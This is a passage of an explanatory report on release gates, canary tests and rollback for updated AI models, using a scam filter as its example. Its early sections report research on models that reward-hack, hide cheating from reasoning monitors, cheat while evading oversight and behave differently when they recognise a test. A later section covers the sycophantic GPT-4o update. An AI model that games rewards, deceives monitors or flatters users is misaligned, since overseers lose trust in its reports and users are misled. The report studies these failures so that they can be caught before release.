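Composer's faults concerned the coding work it was supposed to do. Training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can also make a model behave badly in unrelated situations (emergent misalignment). Researchers at Anthropic used synthetic documents to make a model better at cheating, then trained it on coding tasks from the company's real training, where it learned to cheat. As cheating became established, the model got worse on all six measures of misalignment. It did not get worse on these measures in a comparison run that penalised cheating.

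*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports an attempt to reproduce this with open models and tools. The models consistently learned to cheat across a range of settings. Some tests then revealed severe misalignment, but the rates were neither high nor consistent across all the tests. So the finding that flawed rewards teach models to cheat is better supported than the finding that cheating leads to broader misalignment.

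In some runs of the replication, the researchers added a penalty for moving too far from the original model's outputs, a common way of keeping training stable. Unexpectedly, the models still learned to cheat, while their written reasoning described honest attempts to solve the problem. A rule that keeps each updated model close to the current one could therefore make a fault harder to see without preventing it.

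Training on minor cheating can also lead to more serious cheating. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training models on tasks where cheating did little harm raised their rate of successful cheating on tasks where it did serious harm from 28 to 78 per cent. Training only on tasks without oversight raised the rate of cheating that required evading oversight from 23 to 50 per cent. The effect was greater in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. All the tasks were synthetic and had a similar structure, so the models did not have to generalise very far. Several models also cheated often without such training. Claude Sonnet 4.0, Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini, which newer models have since replaced, each cheated on more than half of the tasks where cheating required both serious harm and evasion.

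A release gate that tests only the service's main task would miss effects like these. After engineers find a loophole in a reward, they should test the model's general conduct as well as the behaviour they corrected. They should also consider reverting to a version from before the loophole appeared, since a candidate that starts from the previous version's weights may inherit more than the original fault.

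How much this matters depends on what the service can do. The risk is greater for coding agents like Composer, which run commands on people's computers, than for a scam filter that can output only a score and so has little room for general misconduct.

### Training on the written reasoning

Approvers also need to know which text the training code scores. One training run at Google put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer.

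Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives measurements from a small training run that did not contribute to any production model. During training, words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions increased by 26 per cent. The share of cheats that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the words stayed about as frequent, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

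If the number of cheats also rose by 26 per cent, then every 100 cheats at the start became 126 by the end, and silent cheats rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone monitoring the model by reading its reasoning would have seen a large improvement.

An approver who sees only a list of rewards and penalties may not notice that some of them also score the reasoning. The version record should therefore include the text that each reward or penalty scored, for at least a sample of training examples. Engineers can also test the reward code before a run by writing two examples with identical answers, only one of which mentions a shortcut in its reasoning, and checking that both receive the same reward.

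## Whether pre-release tests catch a bad version

Checks on the data and the reward code make a bad candidate less likely, but the tests before release have to catch any that engineers still produce. Most of these tests compare the candidate with an earlier version on a limited set of cases, and the comparison can mislead even when everyone is honest and careful.

### How acceptable updates can add up to a worse service

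Drug regulators faced one form of this problem long before AI. In a non-inferiority trial, a company shows that its new drug is at most slightly worse than an existing one. If each new drug only has to come close to the last, a series of small losses can leave patients with a much worse drug. Statisticians call this bio-creep. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) examined whether the same thing would happen to medical AI if a fixed procedure approved each update automatically, as the FDA had just proposed.

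Their acceptability test allows a small loss on some measures in return for a gain on another. Let mₖ(f) be the performance of model f on measure k, where higher is better, and let εₖ be the margin for that measure. A candidate f′ is an acceptable replacement for f if

mₖ(f′) ≥ mₖ(f) − εₖ for every k, and mₖ(f′) > mₖ(f) for at least one k.

The margin is useful because a diagnostic model can often gain a lot of sensitivity by giving up a little specificity, and a rule against any loss would block such an update. Nobody knows a model's true performance, so the company has to show from data that the candidate probably meets both conditions.

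In one example, a model scores 0.80 on both sensitivity and specificity, and the margin is 0.05. Each candidate loses 0.025 on one measure and gains 0.0125 on the other, and the measure that falls alternates from one candidate to the next.

| Updates approved | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8000 | 0.8000 |
| 1 | 0.7750 | 0.8125 |
| 2 | 0.7875 | 0.7875 |
| 3 | 0.7625 | 0.8000 |
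| 4 | 0.7750 | 0.7750 |
| 16 | 0.7000 | 0.7000 |

Each update is acceptable compared with the previous version, because it loses only half the margin on one measure and improves on the other. But after two updates the model is worse on both measures than it was at the start, and after sixteen it has lost 0.10 on each, twice the margin.

This can happen without anyone being dishonest. Feng and colleagues point out that a manufacturer might accept a small loss in performance each time to get a model that is cheaper or needs fewer inputs. They simulated this steady decline and several other patterns under different approval policies. The table shows the approved model's sensitivity at the end of the run for the first two patterns, and its average over the run for the third. Specificity changed in much the same way.

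| Policy | Candidates slowly get worse | Candidates improve, then alternately worsen and improve | Candidates improve as data accumulate (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.574 |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 0.711 | 0.922 |
| Compare with the last approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.840 |
| Compare with the first version | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.845 |
| Compare with all approved versions, under an error budget | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.825 |

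Comparing each candidate with the last approved version failed to stop the steady decline, as expected from the arithmetic. Comparing with the first version stopped that decline but did badly in the second pattern, where the service had improved from about 0.70 to about 0.80 and a candidate could lose most of that gain and still pass. This policy approved about 43 versions, and their quality swung up and down. The FDA's patient monitor example has the same weakness because its margin is set against the original device, which keeps the monitor from falling far below its starting point but still lets it lose what later updates gained.

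The last policy in the table closes both gaps. It requires each candidate to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far, testing from the oldest to the newest and stopping at the first failure. Its error budget limits how often a bad update passes by chance. In the simulations, the budget allowed at most 0.2 expected bad approvals in any window of 15 steps. Spread evenly over 15 candidates, that is an error rate of about 0.013 each, compared with 0.05 under the simpler policies, so the policy requires more evidence to approve an update.

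In the third pattern, retraining nearly always helped, so this caution lowered average sensitivity, which was 0.825 under the error budget and 0.922 when every update was approved. All the policies that allowed updates had reached about 0.95 by the end of the run. The strict policy therefore delayed the gains without lowering final quality, but a service under attack has little time to wait.

All these results assume a stable population, with the same kinds of patients and the same data sources. Feng and colleagues also simulated conditions in which performance rose and fell over time. The error budget still worked if the ranking of the models stayed the same, but when the ranking kept changing, the policy sometimes approved candidates that looked better for a while but were worse on average. The policy finished with a sensitivity of 0.633, lower than the 0.773 of a model that was never updated.

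They recommend checking that rankings are reasonably stable before relying on such a policy. They also suggest a comprehensive expert review every couple of years, with automatic approval for the updates in between. That seems sensible for a medical device, but a scam filter's rankings could change completely within a month because scammers drop the tricks that the current filter catches.

### Approval when conditions keep changing

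*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) addresses this harder case. No single approval rule works well everywhere, so the method runs several side by side and gives more weight to those that have done well recently. One rule approves almost everything, while another requires a statistical test. A further rule always abstains, so the model makes no prediction and a person or another test handles the case. Each abstention carries a fixed penalty δ.

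After each period, the method multiplies every rule's weight by exp(−λ × loss), where λ is the learning rate, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. Suppose it starts with equal weights on a rule whose models have a loss of 0.5 per case and on abstention, which has a loss of 0.2. With λ at 1.6, roughly the value in the simulations, the first rule's weight relative to abstention is multiplied by 0.62 each period. After five periods, the first rule has about 8 per cent of the total weight.

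Feng proves that a suitable λ keeps the average loss below δ plus a chosen margin, however bad the candidates are. The proof assumes that conditions change by at most a known amount at each step, but those changes can depend on the approvals. In one simulation, the data stayed the same until an ordinary statistical test approved a new model, then shifted so that the new model did worse than abstaining. Relying on the test alone worked badly in that simulation, while the method that learned to choose among twelve rules abstained more and more. In all four simulated settings, that method did at least as well as the best fixed rule.

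Tests on real records showed smaller effects, though nobody was trying to defeat the models in these tests. A model trained once to predict deaths in intensive care got slowly worse over ten years, with its average loss rising from 0.08 to 0.10. Approving every quarterly retraining did best, with an average loss of 0.075, and the learning method averaged about 0.08. A model that predicted Yelp ratings from the text of reviews was off by 0.85 stars at first and by 1.15 stars a decade later if nobody updated it. Repeated statistical tests did best on those data, and the learning method almost matched them.

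Feng concludes that unless the model can abstain, none of the policies studied is necessarily safe when conditions shift, and neither is leaving the first model in place. The bound on the average loss comes from the people or tests that take over when the model abstains.

For the scam filter, abstaining would mean sending posts to human reviewers. A platform with a million posts a day and reviewers for 20,000 can abstain on at most 2 per cent of them. A wave of new scams could easily require more abstentions than that, and the guarantee depends on being able to abstain. The method also needs correct labels for a representative sample in every period, and it tracks only one measure of loss. Scammers can exceed its limit on the speed of change within an afternoon.

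### Reusing the same test cases

Labelled test cases are expensive, so teams reuse them. The Fibresolve team tested its second version on the same 300 patients as its first. Engineers learn something about those particular cases from each result, and if they change the model in response, it can end up performing better on the test than in real use.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied an extreme version on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Competitors submit predicted labels and see their score on part of a hidden test set. An attacker can submit random guesses for a set of yes-or-no labels, keep the submissions that score above half by luck, and combine them by majority vote, which adds up their small advantages over chance. With 4,000 test labels and 1,000 random submissions, a normal approximation gives a combined score of about 61 per cent, though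 the attacker is still right only half the time on new cases.

Their remedy, the Ladder, gives out less information. It reports a new score, rounded, only if the submission beats the previous best by a set step. Otherwise it repeats the old best score. With k submissions and n test cases, its error is at most on the order of (log k / n)^(1/3). Under the attack, an ordinary leaderboard's error grows at least in proportion to √(k/n). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 therefore multiplies the ordinary error by ten but raises the Ladder's bound by only about 26 per cent.

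In practice, reuse has done less damage than this theory suggests. Blum and Hardt examined a real contest in which 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions, and found little overfitting. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Researchers have built new test sets for two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original collection process. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 per cent on the new CIFAR-10 test and 11 to 14 per cent on the new ImageNet test, but *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of this to differences in the data. Improvements on the old tests largely carried over to the new ones, as *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) notes.

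One explanation is that most people act as if they were using the Ladder, caring only whether their latest model clearly beats their previous best. Another is that a model cannot have absorbed much information about the individual test cases if an engineer could describe it in a few words to an expert who has never seen the test results.

Years of reusing the image benchmarks did little harm, but accuracy fell by several points or more on a fresh sample from what should have been the same source. For a platform that tests new versions on old scam posts before release, the age of the posts may be a larger problem than overfitting to them.

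#### Loops that search against one test

The reassuring evidence comes mostly from people, who try a limited number of ideas, whereas an automatic loop can try thousands. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose up to eight changes per round to a program that classifies types of forest, for 200 rounds, using the same test set throughout. They then measured each accepted change on 50,000 examples that the loop never used, and called an acceptance false if the change brought no improvement there. The results below are from 30 runs with 2,000 test cases.

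| Rule for accepting a change | Accepted per run | False acceptances, all runs | Final improvement, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the best of the round if it scores higher | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Test each change at the 5 per cent level | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Split one error budget evenly over all possible tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE, the method they propose | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

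Under the simplest rule, nearly one in five acceptances was false. Still, the rule produced the same final improvement as REUSE, so the false acceptances did little harm to average accuracy. They matter more when releases themselves cause problems, for example because users have to get used to a new version, or when a change does harm that the score doesn't measure. The experiment covers only one classification task.

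With REUSE, the program that proposes changes hears only whether the gate accepted each one. It gets no scores and no list of failed cases. The test set can then influence later proposals only through the sequence of decisions, and the method divides its error budget among all the sequences that could have occurred. The number of possible sequences grows quickly, so later candidates face a much stricter test. The smallest true improvement that the method can reliably detect is about

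√(2dL / n), with L = ln(2/δ),

where n is the number of test cases, d is the share of cases on which the candidate and the incumbent get different results, and δ is the part of the error budget assigned to that comparison.

Suppose the platform tests one candidate a month on the same 10,000 posts, each candidate differs from the current version on 5 per cent of them, and the total error budget is 5 per cent. In the first month, the method can detect an improvement of about 0.7 percentage points. In the twelfth, after five approvals, the improvement must be about 1.4 points, so good updates smaller than that will often fail.

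Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, a study with several FDA scientists, tried to reduce this burden for medical devices, where large test sets are hard to obtain. Their procedures pass the error budget of an approved update on to later tests, and account for the fact that successive versions of a model tend to make similar mistakes. In their experiments, the procedures approved substantially more of the good updates while still controlling the rate of bad approvals.

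Keeping test results secret conflicts with human review, because an approver who rejects a candidate would normally explain why, and engineers can only fix a fault they know about. But once she shows them the twenty honest posts that the filter held back, those posts are no longer a useful test. The platform could give engineers full results on one set of posts and keep another set for the release decision only. Replacing the second set every few months would let the platform reset the error budget and keep the scams in the set up to date.

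### Better on average, but wrong where the old version was right

A candidate can improve on every average in the test report and still fail on cases that users have come to rely on. Researchers call such a case a negative flip: the old version got it right and the new one gets it wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, define the negative flip rate as

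NFR = P(new version wrong | old version right).

For example, suppose the current scam filter is right about 900 of 1,000 test posts and the candidate is right about 920. The candidate might have fixed 20 errors and made no new ones, or it might have fixed 60 and made 40 new ones, a negative flip rate of 4.4 per cent. Accuracy is the same in both cases, but in the second, the 40 new errors could all be on posts from honest people selling used phones. The Fibresolve update was closer to the first case, with 2 negative flips among the 222 patients whom the original version had classified correctly, or 0.9 per cent.

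Language models have much higher rates of failure on problems that the previous version solved. Sheng and Lu compared successive versions in five pairs of openly available models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each update raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. But on one small set of programming problems, the old versions had solved 43 to 125 problems, depending on the pair, and the new versions failed on 10 to 17 of these.

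Some of the flips are on easy questions. One asks how much a teacher earns in a week if she teaches five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, with 15 students per class paying $15 each. The older model, Qwen2.5, correctly answered $7,425. Its successor, Qwen3, answered $2,925, which is what she would earn if she taught on only one weekday and Saturday.

*MUSCLE* (2024) reports negative flip rates above 60 per cent for some combinations of update and task. Many of the flips occurred in summarisation, because even a slightly lower score on a continuous scale counts as one. The paper also found more flips when the overall improvement was smaller, which makes sense because a version that is different but hardly better must lose about as many cases as it gains. Frequent small updates may therefore cause more disruption per unit of improvement than occasional large ones, which counts against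 the usual advice to release often.

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports that flips in image classification are most likely when a new model has to recognise additional categories. A filter that learns a new type of scam is in a similar position. The paper's method reduces flips by training the new model to keep clear distances between the old categories. *MUSCLE* reduces them in language models by training a small added component.

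If operators could tell which live requests are likely to flip, they could send those to the old version or to a person. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs, such as low confidence in the new model or a large difference between the two versions' probabilities. None worked best across all tasks and updates. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence ranked a flip as riskier than a non-flip 82 to 85 per cent of the time, but only if they already knew which answers the old model had got right. Without that knowledge, the figure fell to 59 to 63 per cent, and guessing would give 50. They also tried sending the riskiest tenth of requests back to the old model. Of the three cases they highlight, only one gave a clear net gain, and they had picked the warning signs after seeing the results.

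The task is simpler before release because the test cases have known answers and a program can count the flips. Akhtyamov's credit-screening gate, for instance, limits the share of correct answers that a candidate may turn into wrong ones. A human approver who reads the flipped cases together may also see that they all come from one group of users, as with the phone sellers. A count would miss that unless somebody had already labeled the group.

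### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days, even though it had gone through automatic tests, expert testers and a trial with real users. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. A longer account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), acknowledges that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

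The company had released five major updates to the model in about a year. For each update, engineers usually test many small training changes separately, then combine them into one candidate. The candidate in this case combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers.

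OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Suppose, for example, that the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7, so training favours candour. Users rate the candid answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If engineers add these ratings at half weight, the candid answer totals 1.05 and the flattering one 1.15, so training now favours flattery, even though the main signal is unchanged and user ratings are reasonable to measure.

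The candidate version did well in the offline evaluations, which are tests on fixed sets of questions. The company then ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. The release process had no test for sycophancy, although researchers at the company were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

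OpenAI therefore had to choose between good numbers and a vague doubt. It chose the numbers, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because it used measures like thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences between answers, and training had just rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings. If people tend to approve of flattery, this would raise both the reward and the test result, so the test would have been unlikely to reveal the flattery.

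The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see from early use and user feedback that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation), which reduced much of the problem. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. Most users therefore had some form of the bad version for three or four days.

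OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B results looked good and the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions. It would also add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. It would announce even small updates and list their known limitations. In its first statement, the company had said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

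Some of these reforms would catch more kinds of fault than others. A test for sycophancy should catch the next flattering model, but not a fault that nobody has identified yet. Letting testers' impressions block a launch could catch such a fault, but it would also delay some good updates because a tester disliked the tone. OpenAI could measure this trade-off by recording every doubt testers raise before release and checking afterwards whether users' complaints confirmed it.

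Testers noticed something the tests had missed, which supporters of human approval can cite in its favor. But the people who decided to release the update knew about the testers' doubts. The process had no rule for how much weight to give an unexplained doubt.

### Candidates that can recognise a test

All these methods assume that a candidate behaves in testing as it will in use. This is a safe assumption for a scam filter that turns a post into a score. But a large language model may recognise from the wording of a task that it is being tested, and then behave more carefully than it would with a real user. More test cases of the same kind would not fix this, because the model could recognise those too.

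A related problem starts during training, which strengthens whatever behaviour it rewards. A model can learn enough about AI to reason about this. It could then give the expected answers in training and keep a tendency that training would otherwise have removed. The tendency might be one its developers want, but it could also be a bad one.

Engineers can make tests harder for the model to recognise by building them from real requests, with the same format and tools as the live service. They can also compare how often a fault appears in tests and in records of real use. If the fault is much more common in real use, the approver should trust the next clean test report less.

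## Whether staged release and rollback limit the damage

Some bad versions will pass every test. The harm they do depends on how quickly a fault appears during the staged release and whether anyone can still undo its effects.

### How operators judge a canary

A canary release is an experiment in which the operator sends a random share of traffic, perhaps 5 per cent, to the updated model and the rest to the current one. Engineers compare the two groups on a few measures and use a stopping rule to decide whether to widen the release or withdraw it.

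Engineers need separate figures for each version. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a faulty version fails 20 per cent of requests but receives only 5 per cent of the traffic, so the whole service fails 1 per cent of requests, which engineers could mistake for ordinary noise. They also need to run both versions at the same time. If they replace the whole service on Monday and compare it with the weekend before, users' habits will have changed along with the software.

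According to ACM Queue (2018), Google's canary analysis tool checks whether a new version is meaningfully worse than the current one, not whether either is healthy. This keeps engineers from blaming the new version for a network failure that affects both. But a bad new version can also harm the current one, for example through a shared database, so Google recommends checking absolute limits as well.

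On a content platform, the test and control groups can easily interfere with each other. Suppose the candidate scam filter holds back a scam and the scammer reposts it from an account in the control group. The incumbent filter there receives more scams and misses more of them, so the candidate looks better than it is.

Engineers want to stop a bad canary release as soon as possible, so they keep checking the results. An ordinary statistical test set to a 5 per cent false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if they check once. With ten evenly spaced checks, the rate rises to about 19 per cent.

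A sequential test avoids this problem. In a simple form of the test, engineers send equal traffic to the canary and a control group, so each new error is equally likely to come from either group if the versions are equally good. They start a score at 1, multiply it by 1.5 after each canary error and by 0.5 after each control error, and stop the canary if the score reaches 20. If the versions are equally good, the expected score stays at 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the engineers check. If the new version causes three times as many errors as the old one, the score reaches 20 after about 25 errors on average.

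*Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops more general tests for counts of errors and successes. Netflix has used sequential tests that compare a measure's whole distribution, not just its average. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) reports that these tests found bugs and stopped canary releases automatically, so developers did not have to watch each release.

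### How long a rare fault can stay hidden

If a fault occurs independently in a fraction p of interactions, the chance of at least one occurrence in n interactions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Setting this to 0.95 gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. Suppose a service handles 10 million interactions a day and sends 1 per cent of them, or 100,000, to the canary.

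| Fault rate | Interactions for a 95% chance of one fault | Time in the canary | Faults per day after full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 43 minutes | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3 days | 100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 30 days | 10 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 300 days | 1 |

Checking for a one-in-a-million fault would therefore take the whole month between updates. At Cursor's fastest pace of one version every five hours, the same canary would handle about 21,000 interactions per version, enough to reveal only faults more common than about 1 in 7,000.

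Engineers find faults sooner with a larger canary. Giving the canary 10 per cent of traffic cuts the wait for a one-in-a-million fault from 30 days to 3, though the expected number of faults during the wait is still three. A smaller canary limits the harm done before engineers learn of a fault. If complaints take a day to arrive, a fault that affects 1 in 1,000 interactions will occur 100 times in the small canary before anyone hears of it, and 1,000 times in the large one.

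A canary release with no observed faults is also weaker evidence than it may seem. After n interactions without a fault, engineers can be 95 per cent confident only that the fault rate is below about 3/n. A day of 100,000 interactions without a fault is compatible with a rate of 3 in 100,000, which would mean 300 faults a day if the full release handles 10 million interactions a day.

Even these figures hold only if the current model never makes the error. Suppose a candidate raises the rate of a known error from 1 to 2 in 10,000 interactions. The error will probably appear within the first 15,000 interactions, but that doesn't show that the candidate is worse. Engineers need about 235,000 interactions with each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

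Someone or something also has to recognise the fault. Software can count crashes, but it can count the honest posts that the filter wrongly held back only after a reviewer has looked at them. Some faults also come in clusters, so a month-long canary release won't test how the filter handles appeals for disaster relief if there is no disaster that month.

### Slow harms and patient opponents

Some harms take longer to appear than any reasonable canary lasts. For example, honest sellers may put up with delayed posts for two months before they leave, and sending more traffic to the canary doesn't shorten that wait. Operators could keep a small random group on the old version for several months after the release and compare it with everyone else, though that group would miss any improvement.

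Other effects appear only at full scale. If a traffic app tests new delay predictions on 1 per cent of drivers, their route changes barely affect the road, so the swings in traffic that would follow if every driver used the app would not show up in the test.

Scammers can get around a canary release by waiting. If they find a gap in the new filter while it handles only 1 per cent of the traffic, exploiting the gap would reach only that traffic and might alert the engineers, so they do better to wait for the full release. Even scammers who know nothing about the canary can make its results misleading, because they chose their current tricks to beat the old filter. The new filter may therefore look better during the canary than it will once scammers have adapted to it. Operators could pay testers to attack the new filter during the canary, but the testers might not think of what the scammers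 will try.

### The CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024

Staged release protects users only if every kind of update goes through it. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updated Falcon, its security software that watches computers for signs of attack.

Sensor Content includes the program and its machine-learning models. The company tested it extensively, tried it on its own computers, and then gave it to early adopters before general release. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Rapid Response Content specifies which patterns of behaviour the program looks for. The company released it faster because attackers keep changing their methods. An automatic validator checked it, but it was not released in stages.

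The faulty update was Rapid Response Content, which is configuration data. Nobody had retrained a model, so the incident is evidence about release procedures but not about the effects of retraining.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to February 2024, when the company introduced a new type of pattern with 21 fields but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch went unnoticed because the tests and the first four patterns released all had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field. On 19 July, a new pattern required a specific value in field 21. The validator checked patterns as if 21 values would be available, so it accepted this one. The program then tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

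CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and reversed it 78 minutes later. This protected computers that had not yet received the file, but many of the others crashed again before they could download the good version. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* (2024) advised customers to restart them, preferably on a wired network. If that failed, someone had to start the computer in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand, and an encrypted disk might require a recovery key first. About 99 per cent of the Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the release.

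A canary release would almost certainly have revealed this fault. Even if only half of the computers that received the file had crashed, a test on five would have had a 97 per cent chance of causing at least one crash.

CrowdStrike has since adopted staged deployment for this content. An update that passes a canary test goes to successively larger groups, with time to collect data at each stage. Customers can choose when and where to install it. CrowdStrike now also tests every new pattern. Before the incident, it had relied partly on the success of earlier patterns, none of which had used the field that failed.

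### A similar failure in a bot detector

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had a failure closer to an AI update. It uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. A file lists the model's inputs, and Cloudflare regenerated this file every five minutes and sent it across its whole network so the model could keep up with new bots.

On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions filled this file with duplicate rows (Cloudflare, 2025). The file then exceeded the software's limit of 200 inputs, and servers began returning errors. Customers on an older version of the software saw no errors, but all their traffic received a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked bots would also have blocked many real visitors. A canary release checked only for crashes would have missed the incorrect scores.

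The first errors reached customers at 11:28 UTC. Engineers restored an earlier file at 14:30, and all services were working normally by 17:06. One reason for the delay was that only part of the database had changed at first, so good and bad files alternated and the team suspected an attack.

Cloudflare already released software in stages, but not configuration changes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes a second outage on 5 December, after an urgent change meant to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability. In both incidents, security controls kept staff from tools they needed, and some internal systems depended on others that had failed. Operators should therefore make sure they can reach the rollback controls when the service is down.

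By May 2026, Cloudflare was releasing most internal configuration changes gradually, with automatic rollback. Its software now keeps using the last good file if it can't read a new one. However, Cloudflare (2026) attributes an outage that February to a change made as part of this work.

### A release gate and a rollback trigger for robot skills

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, measured a gate and a rollback trigger in the same simulated system. Two robot arms had to fit a peg into a hole, and the researchers retrained the control modules over 13 rounds in each of four runs. Three times per run, they replaced the new candidate with one they had damaged by adding random noise to its weights. They compared three release policies.

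| Policy | Rule | Damaged versions | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Release a candidate if its average reward over 30 test episodes is within 10% of the incumbent's | Refused 12 of 12 | Refused 22.5% of undamaged candidates |
| Rollback | Release everything, but restore the previous version if reward falls more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds | Reversed 9 of 12 | No false alarms |
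| Neither | Release everything | Released all 12 | Reward fell by 14.5% on average |

Qin and colleagues caution that the gate's perfect score was nearly guaranteed, because they had chosen the amount of noise so that damaged versions would fall well outside the 10 per cent limit. The measured losses ranged from 16.0 to 36.4 per cent.

The 22.5 per cent refusal rate is more informative, though it varied widely across the four runs (0, 0, 40 and 50 per cent). Some of these refusals may have been correct, because ordinary training can also make a model worse. The researchers did not establish which undamaged candidates were better.

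All three failures of the rollback trigger came from one run, in which the drops stayed within the 15 per cent limit. The twelve results are therefore closer to four independent observations than to twelve. In a further test with milder damage, the trigger never fired at the lower noise levels, where the average loss in each run was at most 12.7 per cent. This was as designed, since the trigger allows losses of up to 15 per cent.

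A trigger like this can also miss a steady decline. If each version performed 7 per cent worse than the last, the newest would always be about 13.5 per cent below the median of the three before it, so the trigger would never fire. After ten versions, the service would have lost more than half its performance. A fixed lower limit on performance would catch this.

The choice of measure matters as much as the threshold. Qin and colleagues also built a safety layer that blocked forbidden movements. It removed 98 to 100 per cent of violations on five of six tasks, but mostly by replacing the robot's actions with zeros, and the robot completed none of the tasks. As with Akhtyamov's weaker check, the main measure improved while the system stopped performing its task.

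The gate and the trigger work best together, because the gate can stop a bad version before it does harm and the trigger can catch some of those that get through. A shadow test can be run between them. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reports a related simulation of robot upgrades in which shadow testing revealed 40 per cent of the regressions that earlier isolated tests had missed. Rollback succeeded in 79.8 per cent of the cases where behaviour drifted after activation.

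### What rollback cannot restore

Even a perfect rollback changes only what the service does next. People or other programs may already have acted on the bad version's outputs. Kazemzadeh and Naderi therefore propose issuing corrections that identify the affected forecasts and the follow-up they need. The operator can do this only if it has recorded which version produced each output. The scam-filter platform could then rescore every post published under the bad version and remove scams still online, but it could not recover the money victims had sent.

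Labels collected while the bad version was running reflect its mistakes, so engineers who retrain the restored version on them may bring the fault back.

Poisoned data can make the previous version unsafe too. Suppose scammers started poisoning a platform's training data in March and the platform found out in June. The May version would also be contaminated, so the platform would have to return to the February version and lose three months of adaptation, or retrain on clean data while the scams continued. Operators should therefore keep several old versions.

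Rolling back an update does not restore the conditions in which the old version worked. Qin and colleagues point out that a robot skill depends on an environment that may have changed since the skill was trained. Similarly, an old filter may not suit a platform that has since opened in a new country.

The old version may be useless against opponents such as scammers. If the platform released a new version because scammers had learned to beat the old one, rolling back lets them succeed again. The platform needs a fallback that can handle the known attack, such as the old version plus a blocking rule, or human review of the affected kind of post. It should test that fallback before the release, since staff will have little time to do so during an attack.

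#### Restoring the software around the model

Rollback has to restore the surrounding software as well as the weights, because one forgotten setting can break the service. Suppose a platform's old scam filter gave most scams scores between 0.5 and 0.7, and the platform sent posts above 0.5 to reviewers. The new filter gives most scams scores above 0.8, so engineers raise the threshold to 0.8. If they later restore the old weights but forget the threshold, the platform will publish most scams, even though people approved the weights it is running.

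A rollback can easily miss part of a system's state. In the robot experiment, it restored the modules but not the learner's internal record of the best reward so far. That record could still refer to a version no longer in service, which might affect what the learner later keeps. The researchers knew about this mismatch and accepted it.

Operators can find such gaps by practising rollbacks. They could restore an old version on a test system, run saved inputs through it and check that the outputs match the originals. They should also time the full procedure, since OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore an earlier version of GPT-4o.

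### When a provider changes a hosted model

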